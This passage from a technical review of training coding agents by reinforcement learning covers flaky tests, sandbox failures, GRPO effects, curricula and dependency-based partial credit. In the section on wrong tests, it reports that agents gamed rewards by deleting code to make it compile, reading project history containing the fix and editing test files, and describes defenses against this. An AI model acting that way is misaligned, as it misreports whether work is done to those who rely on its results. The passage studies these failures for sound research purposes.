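A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Golubev and colleagues attribute most of the flakiness in their data to calls to external services and floating-point rounding. How common flakiness is depends on the tasks. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) discarded 6.8% of the candidate tasks from SWE-Gym, another collection of GitHub issues, because their results differed across three runs.

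Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, found much less flakiness on SWE-bench Verified. They graded each of 1,929 archived patches three times with four processor cores and three times with a quarter of a core. Only two patches, both for the same task, got inconsistent verdicts. Changes to the environment had more effect than chance, as 16 verdicts changed when they used rebuilt software images. This fits the earlier finding by Yan and colleagues that blocking network traffic was enough to change most of the unstable verdicts on reference solutions.

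Even a tiny failure rate matters when a chain runs many tests. Suppose that each of 14 stages has 6,218 regression tests, the average in SWE-Milestone, and that each test wrongly fails once in 100,000 runs. If the agent's code is correct throughout, the chance of at least one false failure is

$$1-(1-10^{-5})^{6218}\approx 6\% \text{ for one stage}, \qquad 1-(1-10^{-5})^{14\times 6218}\approx 58\% \text{ for the chain.}$$

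The trainer would need 2.4 times as many chains for each recorded success if the reward were all-or-nothing. With a reward for each stage, the same tests would wrongly reject only 6% of the correct results.

The trainer could run every test suite three times and accept the majority result. This would reduce the share of spoiled chains to about 14%, but it would triple the testing time. Rerunning only the tests that failed works better. A correct stage then fails only if the same test fails wrongly twice, which would spoil fewer than one correct chain in 100,000, and the few extra tests take very little time. But the agent's own code may contain an intermittent fault, such as two processes that occasionally interfere with each other, and a second run could hide it. To limit this risk, the trainer can allow a second run only for tests that have also failed occasionally on the developers' code.

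Filtering tasks before training, as Golubev and colleagues did, uses compute only once. The 11,574 grading runs by Ding and colleagues took 68.55 container-hours, or about 21 seconds each. At that rate, 50 runs of each of the 21,336 original issues would take about 6,300 container-hours.

In the hypothetical chain, however, 50 runs would reveal at least one false failure in 96% of the stages, so a filter that removes whole tasks would leave almost none. In practice, a few tests usually cause most of the flakiness, and the trainer can remove those individually.

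### Infrastructure failures recorded as zero

A rollout can also fail because of a fault in its sandbox. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, Kuaishou, 2026) describes early training runs that often collapsed or improved slowly. The team first blamed the learning algorithm, but an audit then found that the sandbox had caused at least one failure in about 16% of rollouts. In the worst cases, the agent received empty outputs for about 40 steps in a row.

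Two faults caused many of the errors. Large software images filled the disks to about 95%, and the constant clean-up slowed the sandboxes so much that 6–7% of rollouts timed out. Wrong environment variables made graders misjudge another 6–7% of samples. After the repairs, the overall error rate fell below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often. The team also changed other parts of the training, so the repairs may not explain the whole improvement.

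These failures are especially harmful in GRPO because it compares rollouts with one another. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (Li, Su et al., 2026) points out that a crashed container and a bad repair both receive zero reward, though only the bad repair reflects the agent's choices.

For example, suppose that two of eight rollouts fix a bug, but the sandbox for one of those two crashes before grading. If the crash is recorded as a zero reward, that rollout gets an advantage of −0.38 instead of +1.73, so training makes a correct repair less likely. The effect is worse when all eight rollouts fix the bug. That group should produce no gradient, but after one crash the affected rollout gets −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38, so the whole update is noise. If all eight repairs are wrong, a crash changes nothing. Infrastructure faults therefore produce spurious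 gradients on easy tasks and cause rare successes on hard tasks to be recorded as failures.

The obvious remedy is to exclude the affected rollouts, so *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports a failed setup as an error instead of a zero. Deciding which failures to exclude is harder. Li and colleagues remove rollouts that ended because a container did not start, compilation ran out of memory or repeatedly timed out, or the conversation exceeded the context length. When a rollout ended because the agent kept repeating itself, they keep only the last step and penalize it. They did not test these rules one at a time because switching off any part of the system in early runs often made training collapse or become unstable.

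Golubev and colleagues warn against excluding rollouts that exceed the context length, because in their experience these often come from an agent stuck in a loop. If training never penalizes the loop, the agent does not learn to leave it and may loop more often. Li and colleagues avoid part of this problem by detecting repetition separately, but a slower loop that never repeats itself exactly could still go unpenalized. The safer rule is to exclude a rollout only if the agent could not have caused the failure. Timeouts are still ambiguous under this rule, because they can come from an overloaded machine or from the agent's own slow code.

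Excluding rollouts with infrastructure failures discards much more work when stages are chained. If 2% of stage-runs suffer such a failure, about 25% of 14-stage rollouts contain at least one. At the 16% rate that the KwaiKAT Team first found, 91% of rollouts would contain one. Unless the trainer can restore a saved copy of the environment, each failure wastes all the stages before it.

### Tests that are wrong every time

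Rerunning a test does not help if its result is wrong every time. Li and colleagues studied an extreme case, in which the agent had to repair code that did not compile and had no tests. A repair that compiles may still be wrong, for instance if the agent deleted the code that caused the error. When the agent was rewarded only for successful compilation, the compile rate rose quickly and then fell back, while the share of correct repairs stagnated.

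They then gave half the reward for compiling and the other half if a language model judged the repair equivalent to the developers' repair. After further changes to how training assigned credit to individual steps, 89.75% of repairs compiled but only 53.0% were correct. About four in ten of the repairs that compiled were therefore incorrect, but would have counted as successes under a compile-only reward.

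Ordinary tests check more than compilation, but agents can find ways around them. Before adding defenses, *LEGO-RL* recorded agents reading the project's history, which can contain the fix, in 4.6–20.5% of cases and editing test files in 2.4–19.4%. In another 2.5% of cases, the grading program itself applied the reference solution, so the result didn't depend on the agent's work. Two defenses, withholding the tests until grading and hiding the project's history, take little compute because neither requires another rollout.

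A grader can also reject correct code consistently. Some graders work without a network connection and store only the packages that the reference solution needs. Ding and colleagues tested such a grader on 11 tasks chosen because they were likely to show the problem. It accepted the reference solution every time but rejected 6 of 15 other solutions that had passed the official tests, mostly because they used a different version of a package. All six passed once the packages they needed were available. These results don't measure how common the problem is, but they show that checking a grader against the reference solution is not enough. Ding and colleagues also report OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, some because the tests reject correct code.

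### What sandboxes add to the cost

Starting sandboxes and sending commands to them takes time even when everything works. Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared four ways to run a sandbox: a single container, a hosted sandbox service, containers managed by the scheduling system Kubernetes, and virtual machines in the cloud. They ran the same fixed commands on each, without a language model. The time a rollout spends on infrastructure is

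$$T = T_{\text{create}} + T_{\text{ready}} + \sum_{i=1}^{S} T_{\text{action},i} + T_{\text{orchestration}}$$

where $S$ is the number of actions and the last term is the time that the scheduling system adds. The rollout pays the first two terms only once, so they matter less as it grows longer.

For a trivial command, the slowest option took up to 110 times as long to start as the fastest. When the work included copying a project, applying a patch and running tests, the gap between the cloud machine and the hosted service shrank to a factor of about 1.9. For rollouts of 150 actions, the fastest option took 23.4 seconds and the slowest 42.5, a difference of 5,316 worker-hours over a million rollouts. The researchers all work for Daytona, which sells a hosted service like the one that started fastest. They tested only one small project, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere.

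The amounts are small compared with the rest of the training. A difference of 19.1 seconds per rollout adds up to about 530 worker-hours over 100,000 rollouts. The 128 processors that Golubev and colleagues used provide that many processor-hours in about four hours, and each of their sandboxes requested only half a processor core.

Sandbox overhead takes up an even smaller share of the time in a chain. Claude Opus 4.6 needed about five seconds per turn on SWE-Milestone, while the sandboxes in this comparison took 0.16 to 0.28 seconds per action, including startup. A chain that keeps one sandbox throughout also starts it once instead of 14 times. Sandbox overhead is therefore a slight disadvantage of short tasks, though large test suites would take longer on any system.

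At large scale, supplying enough sandboxes at once is the harder problem. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform in which one unit of about 160 machines serves 3 million sandboxes a day and up to 380,000 at a time. Many sandboxes can share a processor because they mostly wait for the model, but each still occupies memory while it waits. Jobs took 1.7 times as long when the platform loaded complete software images in advance instead of fetching parts on demand. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) puts later demand at millions of simultaneous sandboxes.

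### Waiting for slow episodes

Golubev and colleagues trained synchronously, so each update waited until every rollout in the iteration had finished and been graded. If most rollouts take ten minutes and one takes an hour, most processors sit idle for 50 minutes. *GLM-5* (2026) describes severe idle time of this kind with long agent rollouts.

Chains make the trainer wait longer for slow rollouts in absolute terms, but not necessarily relative to the average rollout time. If the time for a stage has a standard deviation equal to its mean, a single-stage rollout three standard deviations slower than average takes four times the average. A 14-stage chain three standard deviations slower than average takes only 1.8 times its average if stage times are independent, because slow and fast stages partly cancel out. The trainer still waits about 11 average stage times longer than for an average chain,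 compared with three for the single stage. The relative differences will be larger if difficult chains are slow throughout or if rollouts stop at their first failure.

Asynchronous training avoids waiting for the slowest rollouts by updating the model as soon as enough rollouts have finished, while the others continue. In *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), an unfinished rollout pauses when a new version of the model arrives and then resumes under that version. One rollout can therefore contain text from several versions, and its early parts may no longer represent what the current model would do.

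Trainers correct for this with the ratio between a token's probability under the current model and its probability under the version that produced it. The correction requires accurate records of these earlier probabilities. A software upgrade during the work by Golubev and colleagues silently excluded unlikely tokens from sampling, which made the recorded probabilities wrong. Test scores rose at first, fell after 5 to 10 iterations, and recovered only when the researchers restored the old sampling.

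Asynchronous training can also favor fast episodes. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write programs for data-science competitions. Some of these programs finish in under a second, while others spend much longer training a model. In one text-classification task, the agent settled on a simple method that ran in less than a second, though slower methods scored higher.

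They explain this with a calculation. If the agent chooses action $x$ with probability $\pi(x\mid s)$ in situation $s$ and the action takes time $\Delta t_x$, then the number of samples collected in a period $T$ is about

$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x\mid s)\,T}{\Delta t_x}$$

An action that takes ten times as long would provide a tenth as many samples and have a tenth of the influence on the gradient. The duration-aware update cancels this effect by multiplying each action's contribution by its duration, $\Delta t_x$. This change improved the best solutions by an average of 3.85%. The programs still became faster during training, partly because good programs in these competitions tend to be fast.

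The formula probably overstates the bias for a long training run. If a worker finishes each episode before it starts the next, it eventually completes slow and fast episodes in the proportions the model produces them. For example, if half the episodes take 10 minutes and half take 100, the worker completes equal numbers of both, though it spends most of its time on the slow ones. There is a temporary bias at the start of training, because only the short episodes have finished, but a lasting bias needs another cause, such as a time limit that cuts off slow episodes or a rule that discards old ones.

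*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem at the start of training and solves it by generating several batches of rollouts before the first update, which gives the long ones time to finish. *LoongSage* (2026) warns that the training data can also drift towards short rollouts later, if the trainer takes whatever finishes first. To prevent this, it limits how far newer rollouts can move ahead of older ones. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) similarly takes the finished episodes that started earliest. *VenusRL* (2026) considers the danger smaller, because most systems limit how far rollout generation can run ahead of training. At the limit, no new short rollouts can start, and the long ones catch up.

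Limits on the age of rollouts cause a different problem for chains. *TeleChat to Xing4* can discard a whole group if one member is too old. If each of eight chains had a 10% chance of being too old, the trainer would lose 57% of its groups. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* keeps a long rollout if enough of its text is recent, but excludes the old text from the update. In a chain, the oldest text comes from the first stage, where the agent chose between a hardcoded loop and an interface. This rule would save most of the compute but exclude from the update the choice that whole-chain training is supposed to improve.

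## h1 and KLong: lengthening the task gradually

Training can also follow a curriculum, starting with short tasks, which the model often solves, and moving on to longer ones as it improves. In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested a curriculum of increasingly long chains of school mathematics problems. These need much less compute than chains of code changes, because one rollout takes at most about 1,500 tokens.

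### One reward for up to five linked problems

Each chain joins problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, so that one answer becomes a number in the next problem. In one example, Weng babysits for 50 minutes at $12 an hour and earns $10. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount, or $100. She has half the money and receives $15 from her parents and twice as much from her grandparents, so she still needs $5. That 5 becomes the number of pages in a letter that James writes to each of two friends twice a week, which comes to 1,040 pages a year. The model sees all three problems in one prompt and earns a reward only for the final number.

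Motwani and colleagues trained the small model Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct for 200 steps at each chain length, from one problem up to five. Each step used 16 rollouts of one chain, which makes about 16,000 rollouts over the whole run. They used a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. They compared this curriculum with three other ways of using the same amount of compute. The table gives accuracy on test chains of each length.

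| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 4 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Uniform mix of lengths | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Curriculum from one to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

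Only the curriculum improved accuracy on chains of four and five. The percentages for chains of five correspond to 12 correct answers out of 336 before training and 33 after. The increase is larger than chance would explain, but the model still fails about nine out of ten of these chains.

The result for the uniform mix is suspicious. The mix contains the same lengths as the curriculum, yet accuracy on two problems fell to about a third of the untrained model's, even though the researchers kept the best checkpoint from each run. Their theory predicts that a mix learns more slowly, but not that it makes the model worse. All the runs used the same settings, which may have suited the curriculum better, so the comparison probably overstates how much the order of lengths matters.

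Training only on chains of five also provided some signal. At a success rate of 3.6%, 44% of groups of 16 would contain both successes and failures if all chains were equally hard, and fewer if difficulty varied. After training on lengths one to four, the success rate was 9.2%, and that share would be up to 79% under the same assumption.

### The theory behind the curriculum

If errors were independent, a model that solves 82.8% of single problems would solve 69% of pairs, but it solved only 35%. Motwani and colleagues therefore separate two abilities. Let $p$ be the chance of solving one problem and $\sigma_j$ the chance of correctly carrying earlier results into problem $j$. The chance $s_j$ that everything up to problem $j$ is correct is then

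$$s_j = p\,\sigma_j\,s_{j-1}, \qquad s_0 = 1,\quad \sigma_1 = 1$$

For the untrained model, this gives $\sigma_2 = 0.351/(0.828 \times 0.828) \approx 0.51$. In about half of the pairs where the model could have solved both problems, it failed because it mishandled the link between them.

Next, they ask how reliably a batch of $N$ rollouts shows the direction of improvement. Let $\bar g$ be the gradient estimated from the batch. Its signal-to-noise ratio, which equals the batch size divided by the noise scale $\nu$ that Wei and colleagues use, is

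$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[\bar g]\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert \bar g - \mathbb{E}[\bar g]\rVert^2}, \qquad \text{SNR} \propto N s_h \ \text{ for long chains of length } h$$

The SNR depends on $s_h$ because only complete successes show which choices were right, and a batch contains about $N s_h$ of them. An update achieves $\text{SNR}/(1+\text{SNR})$ of the improvement that a noise-free gradient would guarantee.

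When a model trains directly at the full length $H$, its success rate shrinks like $\alpha^H$ for some $\alpha$ below 1, so the batch must grow like $\alpha^{-H}$. If the model solves each problem in the chain half the time, six problems require a batch on the order of 64 rollouts and twelve require about 4,096. Under the theorem, even the noise-free improvement shrinks like $\alpha^{2H}$. This second penalty is less fundamental because it assumes a fixed step size, and a trainer could offset a uniformly smaller gradient with larger steps.

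The curriculum adds a problem only when the earlier ones are reliable. It moves on from problem $k$ once $p\sigma_k \ge 1-\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ chosen so that $(1-\varepsilon)^H \ge c$, where $c$ is the success rate wanted for the whole chain. For six problems and $c = 0.5$, each step must reach about 89%. At least half of the rollouts then reach the new problem with everything correct, so the reward depends mainly on what they do there. The batch size needs to grow only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, and therefore to $H$. Six problems need about 9 rollouts instead of 64, and twelve need about 18 instead of 4,096. The total compute is then polynomial in the length, provided the gradient for each new skill does not vanish too quickly.

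The experiment did not follow this rule, because training moved on after 200 steps regardless of the success rate. Even the final model solved the second problem only 68% of the time after solving the first. The theorem explains why a curriculum can help, but it describes a stricter schedule than the one the experiment used.

Other work limits the claim further. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) proves that, in its model of reasoning, a curriculum saves samples only if the combined difficulty of its steps is at most a constant factor times the difficulty of the final task. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, study computations in which a fixed rule updates a state at every step. In this setting, the starting model needs to succeed only on short blocks, because the learner can join their solutions.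 The proof relies on each step having a single correct next state.

### What changes when the chain consists of code

Motwani and colleagues assume that the trainer can check only the final answer, but a chain of code changes usually has tests for every stage. Their analysis shows that rewarding each correct step requires a batch size that grows with $H$, as it does with the curriculum. A trainer with good stage tests can therefore avoid exponential growth in batch size without ordering the chains by length.

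The curriculum would still save some compute. With the same number of rollouts at every length from 1 to 14 stages, training would run 105 stages for every 196 it would run in fourteen rounds at full length. Stopping failed rollouts early would save compute in a similar way, so the two savings would overlap.

In the success model, an agent cannot recover from a wrong step. A real coding agent can go back and fix an earlier error, which would make success fall more slowly as tasks get longer. However, agents in *FeatureArc* missed about 95% of earlier errors, so the model's assumption is more accurate for current agents than it first appears.

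The assumption that every step resembles the others is harder to defend. In h1, the fifth problem comes from the same pool as the first, so practice on single problems raises $p$ at every step. In the code-search chain, the third stage requires a parser, which the agent doesn't learn to write in the first two. The theorem also requires every step to succeed at some minimum rate from the start, so a stage that no rollout can pass would block the curriculum.

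The number 10 is equally useful to the next problem however the model computed it, whereas the way an agent writes code affects how easily that code can be changed later. H1 therefore cannot show whether a curriculum would teach an agent to prepare for later changes. A curriculum might even discourage such preparation, because the model could settle into hardcoding at length one, before longer chains begin to penalize it.

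### KLong: raising the time limit

*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied gradual lengthening to a 106-billion-parameter agent. The agent's main task was to reproduce machine-learning papers by writing their code from scratch, as in the PaperBench benchmark. One attempt can take more than 12 hours and produces more text than the model can process at once.

KLong starts with supervised training on thousands of successful runs by a stronger model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet. It cuts each run into overlapping pieces that fit within the model's context limit. Each piece starts with the task description and the turns in which the agent read the paper, followed by a window of later turns whose actions the model learns to imitate. After this training, the average length of the model's attempts rose from 115 turns to 733, and its PaperBench score rose from 38.6 to 55.9.

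Reinforcement learning followed in three phases, with time limits of two, four and six hours. When the limit expired, the trainer stopped the rollout and another language model graded the code against a rubric, a list of the parts a full reproduction should contain. The score rose to 57.3 after the first phase, 58.7 after the second and 62.6 after the third. Because all rollouts ended together, grading backed up while other machines sat idle. The researchers used those machines to start the next batch.

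This reward avoids h1's main problem because a half-finished reproduction earns a partial score, so rollouts still get different scores under a short limit. The equivalent for a chain of code changes would be to stop after a few stages and reward each one that passed.

The evidence that lengthening the time limit gradually helps is weak. Liu and colleagues did not train a comparison model with a six-hour limit from the start, so the later gains may come from more training instead of the staging. Imitation also accounts for 17.3 of the 24 points gained overall.

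Reinforcement learning made little difference on coding tasks outside the training domain. The number of tasks solved rose from 304 to 314 out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified, from 7 to 8 out of 48 on Terminal-Bench Hard, and from 15 to 23 out of 300 on SEC-bench, a set of security tasks. Each of these differences could be due to chance. Training on long research tasks may help slightly with ordinary bug fixing, but these results do not establish that it does.

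### Lengthening from the end

A curriculum can also start near the end of a task and work backwards. In *Where to Start, How to Move*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026) replay a successful run up to a point near its end and let the model finish from there. If at least 12 of 16 rollouts succeed, the starting point moves earlier, and if at most one succeeds, it moves later. The model is always tested on the full task without help.

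On a benchmark of tool use, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 59% of tasks, compared with 52% under ordinary GRPO. Early in training, 26% of its groups contained only failures, compared with 43% for GRPO. On AppWorld, where agents write Python code to operate simulated apps, success rose from 43.1% to 47.2% on the normal test set and from 20.9% to 22.3% on the harder one. Training on AppWorld took about 21% less GPU time because the model did not have to generate the replayed part. Kim and colleagues caution that they did not measure how much results vary between training runs.

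This method would suit chains of code changes in one respect, because the developers' code provides a starting point before every stage. A trainer could begin with the last stage alone and add earlier ones as the agent improves. For a 14-stage chain, each of the first rollouts would then run one stage instead of 14. However, the agent would practice the early design choices last, and it would start from code that is usually sounder than its own. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) offers a partial remedy, which first moves the starting point backwards along successful runs and then adds starting points the model itself has produced.

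### When longer training makes agents worse

In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) test lengthening more cleanly than KLong does, though with web agents. They varied how many steps an agent could take on a website and trained it to imitate its own successful attempts. With a limit of 5 steps, the agent learned quickly but then got worse, and it often stopped too early even when given more steps. With a limit of 20, it learned much more slowly. At first, it learned to go back and click random links as if these actions were useful in themselves, because they appeared in successful attempts.

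A larger experiment compared fixed limits of 10 and 30 steps with a limit that grew from 10 to 30. On the WebVoyager benchmark, the untrained model succeeded on 55.8% of tasks. Training raised this to 59.1% with the fixed limit of 10 and to 64.8% with the growing limit, but lowered it to 45.2% with the fixed limit of 30. The growing limit also did best on WebArena, with 26.1%, compared with 23.8% for the fixed limit of 10 and 19.0% for the fixed limit of 30.

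It is less clear how quickly the limit should grow. In a smaller trial, Shen and colleagues scored 32.3% by raising it in jumps of ten steps and 29.5% by adding one step per round, a difference of less than two tasks out of 62. Their method learns only from successes, so the size of these effects may not carry over to GRPO, which also learns from failures.

Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, found a related limit in supervised training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 59,000 runs by a stronger model, with every run cut off after a given number of tokens. Each trained agent then attempted every Terminal-Bench task eight times.

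| Training runs cut off after | Training time | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 10 hours | 78 | 24 |
| 8,000 tokens | 22 hours | 97 | 25 |
| 12,000 tokens | 35 hours | 111 | 29 |
| 16,000 tokens | 51 hours | 110 | 26 |

The total barely changed between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, because some tasks gained 18 successful attempts while others lost 19. The largest gain, from three to seven successes out of eight, was on a task in which the agent has to get old Fortran code to compile. The build must fail before the agent can repair it.

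Dang and colleagues attribute some of the losses to over-persistence, a tendency to keep working when it no longer helps. In one task, the agent wrote a working web scraper, then broke it while trying to fix a minor formatting flaw. The agent trained on 8,000 tokens solved this task in all eight attempts, and the one trained on 16,000 solved it in five. In another task, successes fell from five to three while the average attempt grew from 13 to 23 turns. Eight attempts are too few to say much about one task, and the agent trained on 12,000 tokens did worse than the 16,000-token agent on both. The average length of all successful attempts is better evidence, since it rose from 10.8 turns at 12,000 tokens to 12.7 at 16,000.

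Over-persistence could cause problems in a chain of code changes, because an unnecessary correction can break earlier features and every extra turn uses compute. Training in two steps, first on 8,000 tokens and then on 16,000, reduced the problem, and the agent succeeded 123 times instead of 110. The count rose to 126 when the researchers kept only the later passages that the first model predicted best, but that small a difference could be due to chance.

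### Which skills need length

Most of h1's gain on the longest chains came from training on shorter ones. Training up to length two produced 43% of the total gain, and accuracy on five-problem chains reached 9.2% after training on lengths one to four. The final round, at length five, added 0.6 points, or two correct answers out of 336, although it contained a third of all the problems in the training rollouts.

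The success model helps to explain this. Between the untrained and the final model, $\sigma_2$ rose from 0.51 to 0.79 and $\sigma_4$ from 0.40 to 0.60, while $\sigma_3$ and $\sigma_5$ hardly changed. Better single-problem accuracy alone would have raised success on chains of five by about a fifth, but success rose 2.75-fold. The model mostly learned to carry a result from one problem to the next, a skill it could learn from pairs but not from single problems.

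This skill also helped on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, where accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after training on single problems. On chains of six to eight problems, which training never included, the final model beat the original even when each had 128 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly found that, after training with a curriculum, a model could solve some problems it had previously failed in all 256 attempts.

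Transfer is less reliable when longer tasks also present the agent with more information. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model by imitation on table-processing tasks that took four actions. It solved 20 of 20 new tasks of that length, 5 of 20 that took eight actions and none that took sixteen. When they hid the contents of tables that the next action did not need, it solved 20 of 20 eight-action tasks and 18 of 20 sixteen-action tasks. The model had learned the individual actions but could not choose among them when it also saw the contents of unneeded tables. Hiding those contents also gave it a hint about the correct action, so the extra information may not explain the whole difference. A codebase that grows at every stage poses a similar problem, and an agent may need practice on large codebases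 to overcome it. Single issues from large projects can provide that practice without chaining tasks together.

Agents got better at recovering from failed commands and backtracking from dead ends with longer training, at least in the terminal and web experiments. But an agent can meet these situations within one long stage, so these gains are more a reason to use long stages than to link many of them.

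For skills that do need chains, a few long ones may be enough. In a separate experiment, Motwani and colleagues cut the number of four-problem chains from 100 to 25 and added shorter ones, keeping the total the same. Accuracy on four problems fell from 16.6% to 15.5%, and training took 32% more tokens. This substitution would be worthwhile for code, where realistic long chains are much harder to build than single issues. It would not help with design choices whose effects appear only after many stages.

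## WEAVE: partial credit for groups of dependent changes

A trainer can also leave a task long and give credit for the parts that work. This is harder when some parts build on others, because a later part can pass its tests while the part it relies on is missing. *WEAVE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds training tasks from several related changes, records which changes depend on which, and uses those dependencies to calculate the reward.

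### Merging pull requests into one task

The changes come from pull requests, which are sets of edits that developers submit to a project for review. Li and colleagues list the functions, types, configuration keys and package dependencies that each pull request touches. They link two pull requests if developers merged them within 90 days of each other and the touched items overlap enough. Rare items count for more. In a project with $N$ pull requests, of which $n$ touch a given item, that item has the weight

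$$w = \log\frac{N+1}{n+1} + 1$$

In a project with 100 pull requests, an item that two of them touch has a weight of 4.5, and one that 60 of them touch has a weight of 1.5. The overlap between two pull requests is the total weight of the items they share divided by the total weight of all items that either one touches, and it must be at least 0.20. Each link points from the earlier change to the later one, and a task contains two to eight linked changes.

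To create a task, the researchers take code that contains all the changes and remove them, latest first. About 35% of the candidate groups fail at this step. The rest provide 3,200 training tasks and 300 test tasks in six programming languages. The agent receives the code with the changes removed, along with a single description of everything to add. It never sees the graph, and it submits one patch.

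A WEAVE test task has 4.9 changes on average, but the developers' combined solution edits only 378 lines in about 8 files, which is less than an average stage of SWE-Milestone.

Partial credit also requires knowing which tests belong to which change. The researchers remove one change at a time from the finished code and run all the target tests. If a test fails only when one change is missing, they assign it to that change. If it fails when any one of several changes is missing, they mark it as ambiguous. When a change cannot be removed separately, for instance because the code would no longer compile, a language model reads the tests and assigns them. On average, 73% of the target tests in a test task are each assigned to a single change. The rest count towards solving the whole task but not towards partial credit.

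### How Graph Credit works

Let $\ell_v$ be the share of its own tests that change $v$ passes, and let $\text{pa}(v)$ be the changes that it directly depends on. The credit for $v$ is

$$c_v = \min\Big(\ell_v,\; \min_{u\in \text{pa}(v)} c_u\Big)$$

A change that depends on nothing gets $c_v = \ell_v$. Since the same rule has already capped each $c_u$, the credit for a change equals the lowest share among that change and all its direct and indirect dependencies. Graph Credit is the average of $c_v$ over all changes that have tests.

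In training, Li and colleagues combine it with three other terms:

$$R = 0.5\,\text{GraphCredit} + 0.25\,\text{Solved} + 0.15\,\text{Flat} - 0.1\,\text{Regressions}$$

Solved is 1 if every target test passes and no regression test fails, and Flat is the share of target tests that pass.

One task in a Python web application requires four changes, each dependent on the one before. They add a column to the database (2 tests), make the column available in the program's data model (3 tests), include it in the server's responses (4 tests) and check it in a web form (3 tests). Claude Opus 4.7 wrote only the server and form changes. Their seven tests passed because they used a stand-in for the database. The table compares that attempt with three hypothetical ones, all without regressions.

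| What the attempt achieves | All-or-nothing | Flat test score | Graph Credit | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server and form only | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Database and data model only | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Everything except one database test | 0 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |

An all-or-nothing reward gives the three incomplete attempts the same score. Flat scoring ranks the attempt without a database column above the one that completed only the database change. Li and colleagues use the term "phantom credit" for points an agent earns on changes whose prerequisites are missing. Graph Credit removes these points, but it penalizes a small early mistake heavily. A single failed database test lowers the Graph Credit score as much as leaving out the server and form changes, and only the flat term in the combined reward separates those two attempts.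 Each rollout still receives one number, so Graph Credit cannot reward individual actions.

### How reliable is the graph?

The cap is only fair if the later change needs the earlier one. Li and colleagues had three experts judge pairs of pull requests from 30 projects, and the experts identified 219 real dependencies. Only 38% of the 50 links that their method scored highest were among these dependencies, and only 29% of the top 100. The simpler methods they compared it with, such as counting shared files, did worse. Later filters remove some false links, such as those between copies of the same change. But many of the remaining links probably join changes that are related without needing each other, and the cap then penalizes an agent for failing at an earlier change that the later one didn't need.

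The way the researchers assign tests makes this more of a problem. If a test of the web form needed the database column, it would fail when either change was missing, so they would mark it as ambiguous and leave it out of the partial score. The tests they assign to the form by removing changes therefore pass without the column. Withholding credit for those tests can still be sensible, since a form field for a nonexistent column is useless, but the justification has to come from the graph.

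Across eight models in two agent programs, flat scores on the test tasks exceeded Graph Credit by an average of 10.5 points. That figure is uncertain because some of the published scores are inconsistent. A solved task has a Graph Credit of 1, so average Graph Credit can't be lower than the share of tasks solved, but the published average is lower in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and agent program.

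### Training results

Li and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 4 billion and 35 billion parameters, first to imitate GLM-5.2, a stronger open-weight model. GLM-5.2 attempted each training task three times, and the researchers kept 2,304 of the 9,600 attempts, all with a Graph Credit of at least 0.85 and no regressions. For comparison, they built two other data sets from the same projects, one of single pull requests and one of pull requests merged within 30 days of each other. Each model trained on about 158 million tokens from each data set.

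Reinforcement learning with GRPO then ran for 400 updates, each with 8 rollouts on each of 16 tasks, for a total of 51,200 rollouts. The tasks became more complex over three phases of about equal length. The first phase used tasks with at most three changes and two links in a row. The second allowed up to five changes and three links in a row, and the third included all 3,200 tasks.

The table gives the results for the smaller model.

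| Training | WEAVE test tasks solved | Graph Credit | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 8.6% | 50.4% |
| Imitation on single pull requests | 6.0% | 12.4% | 54.2% |
| Imitation on pull requests merged close together | 6.7% | 13.5% | 55.1% |
| Imitation on WEAVE tasks | 9.0% | 17.8% | 57.8% |
| WEAVE imitation, then all-or-nothing reward | 9.7% | 18.4% | 58.3% |
| WEAVE imitation, then flat reward | 10.7% | 18.8% | 59.0% |
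| WEAVE imitation, then combined reward | 12.7% | 23.4% | 61.0% |

The imitation results favor larger tasks. Training on groups of dependent changes beat training on single pull requests even on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of single issues, by 3.6 points for the smaller model and 2.8 for the larger. However, the token budgets were equal only for the training, and generating successful attempts at larger tasks probably takes more compute.

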